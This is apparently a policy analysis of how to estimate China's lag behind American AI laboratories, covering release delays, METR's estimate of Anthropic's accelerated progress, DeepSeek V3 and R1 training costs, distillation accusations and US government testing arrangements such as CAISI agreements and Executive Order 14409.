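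Distillation sometimes sets a minimum for the internal gap. If a Chinese laboratory needed an American model's outputs to reach the same level, its own model must have reached that level after the American release, so the internal gap must be longer than the American release delay. This reasoning fails if the Chinese laboratory could have reached that level without distillation, or if someone stole the American model before its release.

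The formula works better if the delay is measured for a level of capability instead of a particular model. The American delay then runs from the day any American laboratory first has a model that good to the day any American laboratory releases one. Even if Anthropic never releases Model 2, the American delay ends if OpenAI releases an equally good model three months later. Lotz quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart." As long as at least one of them keeps releasing its best models, competition limits how long the national delay can be.

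Collecting information about the Chinese delay is also part of American intelligence agencies' job. An agency might learn from an intercepted message or a talkative engineer when a laboratory in Hangzhou first had a model working, and it could understand that date without knowing anything about American models. Knowing only the Chinese delay would narrow the range just as much as knowing only the American delay.

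### A longer delay takes months to show

The formula uses the American delay for the older model that the Chinese laboratory has just matched. For DeepSeek V4, that is the delay for models as good as GPT-5 in the middle of 2025. How long Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in 2026 does not affect the calculation, and neither does its pause in November.

Suppose that Chinese laboratories reach each level of capability nine months after American ones and release their models a month later. American laboratories wait two months before releasing theirs, so the public gap is eight months. In November 2026, they begin waiting six months. The Chinese equal of an American model that starts working that month won't be released until September 2027, ten months later. Until then, every new Chinese model matches an American one from before the change, so the measured public gap stays at eight months.

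Suppose American laboratories start waiting six months to release their models instead of two, while Chinese laboratories still wait one. The public gap falls from eight months to four, but the internal gap is still nine (4 + 6 − 1). An analyst who believes American laboratories still wait two months will calculate an internal gap of five (4 + 2 − 1) and report that China has cut the American lead almost in half, when only the American release delay has changed.

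A steady release delay does little harm, because an analyst can estimate it once and keep using that estimate. A changing delay can look exactly like a change in China's progress, which is about the best argument that an agency needs to know the domestic frontier. Still, the agency might not need to see any unreleased models to avoid the mistake. Anthropic announced its pause publicly, and an analyst who read the announcement would know to revise the estimate of the American delay, but not by how much.

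If every American laboratory stopped releasing new models, the distortion would depend on how the analyst measured the gap. A gap measured in capability points would start to shrink as soon as Chinese laboratories released a model better than their previous best. A gap of eight months would stay the same until a Chinese model passed the last American release, and then drop to zero. Chinese laboratories would seem to have caught up suddenly, even if American laboratories had kept the same lead with their unreleased models.

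A lag in months also measures only how long ago American laboratories had the capabilities China has now. Officials often want to know how long China will take to reach the capabilities American laboratories have now. The two numbers are the same while both countries progress at a steady rate. They differ when an American laboratory makes a sudden advance and keeps it secret, because the measured lag won't reflect the advance until a Chinese model reaches that level.

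### The same months can hold more progress

When AI improves faster, the same release delay hides more capability. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. By then, the evaluator METR was about a month into an 11-week examination of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, working inside the company.

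METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a statistical margin of 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer to 1.3 or 3.

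On Epoch's index, the frontier had advanced by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, or just under 5 points every four months. If the points on Anthropic's index are about the same size, 1.9 times that rate would add almost 9 points in four months. The public gap that spring, between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5, was 9.4 points. At the faster pace, a four-month release delay could therefore hide nearly as much capability as the whole public gap.

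The estimate is uncertain and covers only one company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other laboratories' models. At that rate, a four-month delay would hide about 6.5 points. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

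METR also published scores that show the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. Model 4, an unreleased model that finished training in September or October 2026, scored 178.6, according to *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a report by another Chinese outlet, 新智元. Anthropic's best public model, Opus 5.5, scored 174.5. On the same assumption about the size of the points, the 4.1-point gap equals about three and a half months of progress at the old pace and a little under two months at the new one.

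That is a modest lead for the internal model, and the people who spoke to Mills in November described a much bigger one. They may have been thinking of newer models, since Kaplan's chart shows a large jump in November, or of particular skills such as mathematics. The benchmarks may also understate the improvement. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete tests of AI research ability no longer captured increases in what its models could do. An agency with full access to Model 4 would have the same difficulty measuring the improvement.

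Unreleased models can also change an analyst's view of the trend. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change of pace, but that the internal models rule out this reading. This is good evidence that knowing about your own country's unreleased models matters for forecasting. But Anthropic had already published an estimate of the acceleration, about 1.7 times, which was well within METR's margin of error, so the public was not far wrong about its size.

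Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Analysts can also go wrong when they infer what a laboratory holds from its spending on computers. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said in December that people tend to overestimate how much computing power the company's models take to train. 机器之心 reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each. An analyst who assumed that a better model must have needed a much larger training run could easily have misjudged Anthropic's progress.

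If the acceleration has not reached China, the lag in months should grow, but as with a longer release delay, the change would take time to appear. DeepSeek V4 matched a model from August 2025, before METR thinks Anthropic sped up. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, only two months after the speedup. Neither comparison could show much about how the faster pace had affected the American lead by the autumn of 2026.

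### What Mythos Preview adds to one comparison

Leaving out Mythos Preview made Kimi K3 look much closer to the American frontier in building attacks. CAISI's July 8, 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2 lets us check whether the same is true in other subjects, because it includes Mythos Preview as well as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were both sold to the public.

Mythos Preview was almost certainly still restricted on that date. CAISI names Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as examples of publicly released models that beat GLM-5.2 at hacking. It leaves out Mythos Preview, even though that model beat GLM-5.2 by more than either of them on one of the two hacking tests. Nine days later, the risk-analysis company RANE still described Mythos as unavailable to the public. Anthropic had made it available only to selected organisations, so it counts as unreleased here.

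| Test | GLM-5.2 | Better of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Gap without Mythos | Gap with Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% | 19 points | 36 points |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 70.5% | 65.6% | 31 points | 31 points |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% | 36 points | 38 points |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 89.6% | 12 points | 14 points |
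| FrontierScience | 74.5% | 79.5% | 83.0% | 5 points | 9 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% | 4 points | 4 points |

Adding Mythos Preview nearly doubles the American lead on ExploitBench. It adds about 2 points to the lead on PortBench and nothing on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GPT-5.5 did better. The three mathematics tests are too easy to show whether Mythos Preview changes the lead.

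Only the ExploitBench difference is clearly too large to be due to chance. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by more than 16 points on that test, and CAISI gives a margin of error of about 1 point for each score. On PortBench, each model's margin is about 2.5 points, which is more than the difference between their scores. An analyst who didn't know about Mythos Preview would have judged the gap in most fields about as well as one who had its full results.

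The hidden lead was in building attacks, probably because that ability led Anthropic to hold the model back. OpenAI slowed Astra over the same kind of danger. If laboratories withhold models mainly when they are dangerous, public comparisons will often miss the abilities that intelligence agencies care about most. Applying a single release delay to all of AI would then overstate the delay for most subjects and understate it for hacking.

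The results also show how competition shortens the national delay. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview and OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5. Anthropic restricted access to its model, but OpenAI sold GPT-5.5, which was about as good at solving hacking puzzles and rewriting programs, so the restriction hid almost nothing about American capability in those skills. But neither of the two public models in CAISI's comparison had caught up with Mythos Preview at building attacks by July.

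However, the comparison leaves out Fable 5, a public model that Anthropic had released by then, though the US government had it pulled around June, according to Vonk (2026) in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*. Customers could use it by mid-July, when Moonshot compared Kimi K3 with it. If Fable 5 was much better than GPT-5.5 at building attacks, some of the 16 points that seem to come from an unreleased model should be counted in the public gap.

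CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, in February 2026. Adding Mythos Preview, a stronger model, to the comparison doesn't change that four-month lag, because Opus 4.6's release date stays the same. To estimate the gap between the companies' internal models, an agency would need to know when Anthropic first had a model as good as Opus 4.6 and when Z.ai first had GLM-5.2 working.

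Mythos Preview was not Anthropic's best model either. The company had already replaced it with Mythos 5, and according to 新智元 it finished training Model 2 that same month. An agency that added Mythos Preview to its comparison in July 2026 would still have been judging China against an American model from April.

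## Interpreting a surprising release: DeepSeek V3 and R1

In January 2025, officials most needed to know how DeepSeek, a start-up owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, had produced models close to the best American ones, apparently for less than $6 million. Knowing how many months a Chinese model trails does not explain how its developer got that far. If DeepSeek had found a new method, American laboratories needed to learn it. If it had copied American models or smuggled chips, the government could try to stop that. If costs had simply kept falling at the usual rate, there was little to do except expect further declines.

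### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024. The model's mixture-of-experts design saves computing power by using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the cost of training V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export controls.

| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
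|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to long documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training, which shapes how the model responds | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek stated that the total left out its earlier research and trial runs. The total also excludes salaries and the price of buying chips. So $5.6 million is roughly what renting the chips for V3's final training run would have cost.

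R1 followed on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained version of V3, rewarding correct answers to problems whose answers could be checked. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, four months earlier, but had not published its method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's method in detail and puts R1 about level with o1 in mathematics, with 79.8% against o1's 79.2% on a well-known American school contest. R1 was much weaker on a test of factual knowledge, scoring 30% against o1's 47%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's announcements because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China.

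V3 drew little attention outside the industry. R1 came with a free app, which reached the top of Apple's App Store and shook the American stock market, as NBC DFW reported. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, a loss of nearly $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. Fist later told Congress that the U.S. government had at first relied on DeepSeek's analysis of its own models because the government had no analysis of its own.

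Commentators drew opposite lessons from the same papers. On January 29, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. The same day, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that the releases made the controls more important than before.

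### Four explanations

DeepSeek may have found methods that American laboratories lacked. Its engineers trained V3 partly with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster to process, and they greatly reduced the memory the model needs for long texts. They also trained a version of R1, R1-Zero, without human-written examples of reasoning, and its score on the school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. To judge whether any of this was new, an analyst would need to know which methods American laboratories had found but not published.

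Even Amodei left open whether US labs already had V3's innovations. He called them "genuine and impressive" but discussed their spread only "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them." OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, was more forthcoming about R1, writing on X that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas that led to o1. If he was right, DeepSeek was only catching up with OpenAI on those ideas.

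A more mundane possibility is that the cost of training a model this good had fallen everywhere, and DeepSeek was the first to publish its figure. Testing this would require knowing how much an American developer spent to train a comparable model, and when.

DeepSeek may also have distilled American models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep records of who uses their models, which could show thousands of accounts sending similar requests, paying by the same methods or connecting through the same servers. Outsiders can sometimes notice that a Chinese model imitates an American one, but they cannot search the companies' records.

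Finally, DeepSeek may have had many more chips than it disclosed. An analyst who knew American training costs could better judge whether 2.8 million hours was believable, but would still need information about China to determine how many chips DeepSeek owned.

These explanations can overlap. A company could train a model at an ordinary cost, improve it with distilled outputs and also own many smuggled chips.

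The American facts that help interpret V3 and R1 are training costs, unpublished methods and account records, not the abilities of unreleased models. Anthropic had been selling Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American model in most of these comparisons, since June 2024. An agency that asked laboratories only what their unreleased models could do would have learned little about why V3 was cheap. The DeepSeek episode is therefore better evidence that agencies need to know what happens inside American laboratories in general than that they need to know how capable unreleased American models are.

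### Amodei's calculation

Amodei had facts about Anthropic that other commentators lacked. He revealed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train and had been trained nine to 12 months before he wrote. He believed DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December 2024. That made V3 close in performance to American models seven to ten months older. It was also cheaper, but by much less than people were saying.

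To decide whether the lower cost was surprising, Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. On that trend, a model as good as Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper to train. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by an amount that would halve the necessary spending, so V3 could have cost an eighth as much as Sonnet and still been on trend. He concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that."

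The conclusion depends on which dates he compares. At his rate, costs take nine and a half to 12 months to fall by a factor of three to four, which is about the time from Sonnet's training to his essay. But he estimates that the two training runs were only seven to ten months apart. The table shows how much costs should have fallen over each period, and what Sonnet would have had to cost for V3's $5.6 million to be exactly on trend.

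| Time between training runs | Expected fall at 4x a year | Expected fall if V3 is also 2x worse | Sonnet's cost if V3 is exactly on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2x | 4.5x | $25 million |
| 10 months | 3.2x | 6.3x | $35 million |
| 12 months | 4x | 8x | $45 million |

V3 was about on trend if Sonnet cost $30 million, but cheaper than the trend predicts in every row if Sonnet cost $50 million. Both figures fit "a few $10M's," and Amodei declined to give the exact cost, so readers could check his reasoning but not determine whether V3 was on trend.

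His other inputs are uncertain too. In 2020 his team had estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of only about 1.7 a year. He thought progress had since sped up, and his fourfold guess also includes better hardware and engineering. Whether V3 was worse than Sonnet depends on the task. In DeepSeek's tests against an October 2024 update of Sonnet, V3 fixed 42% of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified while Sonnet fixed 51%, but V3 scored 90% on a set of mathematics problems while Sonnet scored 78%. Without the twofold allowance for quality, the costs in the last column would all halve, and V3 would look like a real advance.

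DeepSeek's papers are also consistent with an earlier training date. V3's knowledge ends in July 2024, and pretraining took 2,664,000 chip-hours, or 54 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. The company could have finished pretraining as early as late September, which would put V3 five to eight months behind Sonnet.

Amodei did better with R1. He thought it had probably been very cheap to produce once DeepSeek had V3, because laboratories had only just begun to spend money on this kind of reinforcement learning. He wrote that, at that stage, raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Eight months later, DeepSeek disclosed that R1 had cost $294,000, about 5% of V3's cost. This is an example of how knowing your own laboratory's work can help you understand a competitor's.

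In April 2025, Fist told a House committee that DeepSeek's best work was "about eight months behind the state of the art." He based this on Sonnet having reportedly finished training about eight months before V3, citing Amodei's essay in a footnote. Counting from Sonnet's release would have given six months. Fist had in effect corrected the gap between public releases for Anthropic's release delay, which he could do only because Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published the training date.

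Fist also testified that V3 was not far off the usual cost trend, but his figures fit that poorly. He put V3's cost at about a tenth of that of an equivalent American model from eight months earlier. The fourfold annual fall in cost that he used would be a factor of only 2.5 over eight months. The eight-month gap also applies better to V3 than to R1, which matched a version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December.

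### How the cost trend changes the odds

An analyst can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a fact like Sonnet's cost should change the probability of each explanation. The analyst starts with a probability for each explanation, called the prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 100% gives the updated probabilities, or posteriors.

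Suppose a Chinese laboratory reports training a model nearly as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $5.6 million. Two analysts start with the same priors. One knows what American laboratories pay and how fast the cost is falling, so the figure doesn't surprise them. The other believes that such models cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars and that the cost falls slowly. All the numbers in this table are invented, and each explanation is a possible main reason the reported cost was so low.

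| Main explanation | Prior | Likelihood, trend known | Posterior, trend known | Likelihood, trend unknown | Posterior, trend unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 10% | 60% | 13% | 60% | 21% |
| Ordinary fall in costs | 50% | 40% | 43% | 4% | 7% |
| Distillation | 20% | 50% | 22% | 50% | 36% |
| More chips than disclosed | 20% | 50% | 22% | 50% | 36% |

For the informed analyst, the product for the ordinary explanation is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. The four products add up to 0.46, so the explanation's posterior is 0.20 / 0.46, or 43%. For the other analyst, the product is 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.02 and the total is 0.28, so the posterior is 7%. Both read the same papers, but the informed analyst thinks an ordinary fall in costs is the most likely explanation, while the other has almost ruled it out.

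The uninformed analyst shifts probability away from the ordinary explanation, mostly to distillation and hidden chips. Such an analyst could easily respond to a normal price decline by recommending a crackdown on smuggling.

The cost trend doesn't distinguish between the remaining explanations, so the analyst needs other facts. In both posterior columns, distillation and hidden chips are equally likely, and a new method is 60% as likely as either. Suppose the informed analyst learns that an American company has found heavy, suspicious use of its models by DeepSeek. If such a finding has an 80% chance when distillation is the main explanation and 30% otherwise, the probability of distillation rises from 22% to 43%.

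The example is also a little unfair to the uninformed analyst because it makes them both wrong and confident about American costs. A more cautious analyst might give equal weight to both views of the trend. The likelihood for the ordinary explanation would then be 22%, halfway between 40% and 4%, and its posterior would be 30%, so admitting ignorance would correct much of the error. Many people in January 2025 were not this cautious. They believed that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, which compares one training run with whole companies' spending.

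### What outsiders could work out

Anyone who read V3's technical report could have avoided that mistake, because DeepSeek listed what the $5.6 million left out. The reported chip hours were also possible to check. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and token, so V3's pretraining needed roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Dividing by 2,664,000 hours gives about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip. That is a believable rate, about a third of the H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its top speed with 8-bit ones. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes a similar check with general formulas. It predicts about 2.5 million chip hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported, and concludes that V3's design still follows the known relationship between computing power and performance.

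Anyone can count V3's parameters by downloading it, but as Amodei noted, outsiders cannot verify how many tokens of text DeepSeek trained it on. If DeepSeek used twice as many as it reported, it would have needed about twice as many chip hours.

Public price lists gave a rough idea of the cost trend. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Sonnet was better on almost every benchmark at about a tenth of the price. Prices therefore fell by a factor of more than six per year, even faster than Amodei's guess. Prices are an imperfect guide to training costs because they also depend on profit margins and the cost of running a model. But an analyst who had checked them would not have been surprised by a rapid decline in costs.

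Like everyone else, Amodei relied on outside reporting for DeepSeek's chip count. The research firm SemiAnalysis had reported that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion, though Amodei warned that the figure might be wrong. V3's training run used about 4% as many chips. The estimate, which came from studying the chip industry rather than from inside an American AI laboratory, explained how a small company could do so much research.

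So outsiders could have established within days that V3's reported cost was plausible and that DeepSeek's total spending was much higher. They could have guessed that the cost was roughly on trend. They could not have known which of DeepSeek's methods American labs already knew, or whether DeepSeek had distilled American models.

Outsiders also took longer than insiders to notice V3. Amodei wrote that it should have caught people's attention in December and that Anthropic had certainly noticed. Anthropic's staff were reading the same public report as everyone else, but DeepSeek's figures would have meant more to people who trained models for a living.

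### What later evidence added

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. In the expanded paper, DeepSeek gave R1's cost for the first time and disclosed that it had used another Nvidia chip, the A100, for early experiments on a smaller model. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company had "basically showed its hand."

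DeepSeek also told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The reviewers could not check this because DeepSeek did not publish its training data. Lewis Tunstall, another reviewer, could not be completely sure but thought that attempts to replicate R1 showed that the published method was good enough without copying. Those attempts are useful evidence because they did not depend on DeepSeek's honesty or on any American laboratory's records. They show that DeepSeek could have managed without copying, but they do not show whether it did.

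DeepSeek did acknowledge in the paper that V3 might have learned from OpenAI's models through indirect distillation, since some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by those models. OpenAI could not have detected this from its account records, because the answers were already on the open web.

American companies soon matched DeepSeek's prices. In September 2025, NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average to use than DeepSeek's best model at the time, for similar performance. Amodei had predicted that American companies would also lower their costs. NIST compared the cost of using newer models, so its finding supports his account of V3 only indirectly.

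### The distillation accusations

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1 came out, according to Taipei Times (2026). On February 12, 2026, it sent a memo to the House committee on China accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. In passages The News International quotes, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees disguise where their requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond to Reuters.

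Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic thought it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools, vision |
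| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

TechInformed noted that none of the three had responded publicly by the time it published.

The published evidence does not establish that distillation explains DeepSeek's surprising results in 2025. Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's activity and did not mention V3 or R1, and OpenAI's memo was largely about work on R1's successor. Some writers still treated the accusations as the explanation. Just Security called it "now clear" that China's apparent efficiency had not come from engineering alone, and Yusuf Mahmood told the House committee in April 2026 testimony that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack.

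Distillation from Claude is also a poor explanation for V3's low cost. DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples for R1 averaged about 5,400 tokens. At that length, 150,000 exchanges would contain 0.8 billion tokens, or about 0.005% of the text in V3's pretraining, which accounted for 96% of the cost. But those exchanges would equal nearly a fifth of the 805,000 examples used to fine-tune R1. Distillation on this scale could make a model noticeably better without making its main training run any cheaper. OpenAI has not published comparable figures, so the total including distillation from its models might be much larger.

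The MiniMax case shows how account records can help an analyst anticipate a release. Anthropic detected the activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic introduced a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. An agency that learned this at the time would have known that a Chinese release was coming, roughly which skills it would emphasise, and where some of those skills had come from.

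In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into Kimi K3. The Chinese government rejected the accusation and said the country's AI industry had made its progress independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026).

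Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had gone public on July 1. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other AI experts called the accusations political and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

Xian's answer is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built all of Kimi K3 from Fable 5, but a weaker one against the likelier possibility that Moonshot used Fable 5's outputs late in training. DeepSeek's post-training of V3 would have taken less than three hours on the chips it used for pretraining. Kimi K3 is about four times as large as V3, and its post-training was probably far more elaborate, but 15 days could still be enough for a final round. Moonshot may also have been able to reach Fable 5 before July 1, because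 according to Vonk, the US government pulled the model from sale around June.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites Kimi K3's poor hacking scores as some support for the accusation, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests to Claude. But Moonshot may have put little effort into hacking, which would produce the same scores. Anthropic's records of who queried Fable 5, and when, would be much better evidence than the scores or the timing, though they were not public.

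### Facts from interested sources

The people who supplied the American facts wanted a particular policy. Amodei wrote that his main goal was to defend export controls on chips, which also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic made the same case a year later, arguing that distillation itself requires advanced chips and that the distillation accusations therefore strengthened the case for restricting chip exports.

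The two arguments explain Chinese progress differently. In January 2025, Amodei took no position on distillation. He attributed V3's low cost to an ordinary trend and concluded that DeepSeek's success did not show that the controls had failed. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories' advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and again concluded that the advances did not show that the controls had failed. Both explanations could be right, since they concern different models and times. But because Anthropic reached the same policy conclusion from both, a reader has reason to check its facts carefully.

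Selective disclosure is a more practical worry than false figures. Amodei published a training date and a vague cost but withheld the exact cost and Anthropic's unpublished methods. Publishing the exact cost would have weakened his argument if it was $50 million and helped it if it was $20 million. Anthropic likewise published the number of DeepSeek's exchanges but not their dates, which would show whether they could have affected R1.

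Some of what Amodei revealed is easier to believe because it did not suit his company. He praised DeepSeek's engineering and admitted that one of the world's best models had cost only tens of millions of dollars, which suggested that competitors could afford to build one. OpenAI's separate accusation also makes Anthropic's more credible, though both companies compete with DeepSeek.

The other side had interests too. A low training cost was good publicity for DeepSeek. Nvidia, which wanted to keep selling chips to China, said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export controls. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department enforces those controls, said the NIST results showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind."

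An agency limited to public information would have had to choose among these accounts without seeing the records behind them. With access to Anthropic's financial records and user logs, it could have looked up what Sonnet cost and when DeepSeek's first suspicious request arrived.

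## What American agencies can see inside American laboratories

As far as the public knows, no American intelligence agency has that kind of access to a laboratory's accounts and logs. The government learns about unreleased models through testing agreements, an executive order and private briefings, and nearly all of what it learns depends on the companies' consent.

### CAISI's testing agreements

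The oldest formal arrangement dates from August 2024, when the body that became CAISI announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

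CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testing these versions measures ability more accurately, because a model that refuses to write an attack scores zero whether or not it could write one.

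The tests cover more than hacking. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, including on biology and software development. A government body therefore had its own results for o1 when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and compared it with o1. As Fist told Congress, the US government still relied on DeepSeek's own analysis at first. The presidency changed hands the day R1 came out, which probably made a response harder, but the episode suggests that access to American models is of little use unless someone is ready to test the Chinese one.

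The original agreements gave CAISI access to "major new models" before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No law required companies to sign. Neither Meta nor Safe Superintelligence is among the five companies in these announcements.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump gave the NSA a central part in testing American AI when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The order sets up a classified test and a voluntary scheme for early access.

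The test measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA's director consults other officials and then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." Companies can refuse to give access to a model, but they can't refuse the label. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained about this in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. In practice, the NSA can test a model already on sale by buying access to it, but it needs the developer's help to test an unreleased one.

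Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask whether a model in development would count as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval.

The 30 days end with the release to partners, which may come long before the public release. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 and was still withholding it from the public in July. Under the scheme, officials could have begun testing it in March.

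But 30 days is short compared with some release delays. If a laboratory uses a model internally for four months before giving it to anyone else, officials who get the full 30 days still won't know about it for the first three months. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing ceremony, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, his AI adviser, welcomed the shorter period because laboratories could comply without delaying their releases. Trump's confidence in the American lead thus helped to limit what officials would see of unreleased American models.

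Outsiders cannot check how the scheme works. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished it by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that a top official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but later in August its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. In September the administration reached an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for the records, but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

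### Memorandum 11 and private briefings

Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on the use of AI in national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs agencies to cooperate with AI companies so that staff throughout the national security agencies can use the best models. Analysts who study China could learn a lot about what American AI is good at by using these models every day. But the memorandum covers working tools, and a laboratory's experimental models may be too expensive, unreliable or secret to supply.

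NSPM-11 also directs the defense and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to work with companies to secure data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could include joint testing and information sharing. Officials who help a company guard its most valuable models would presumably learn that those models exist.

Companies can also tell officials about their unreleased models, as OpenAI did before releasing its first reasoning model in 2024. A briefing can include things that no test measures, such as how far ahead a company thinks it is. But the company chooses what to discuss, when and with whom, and officials may have no way to check what they hear.

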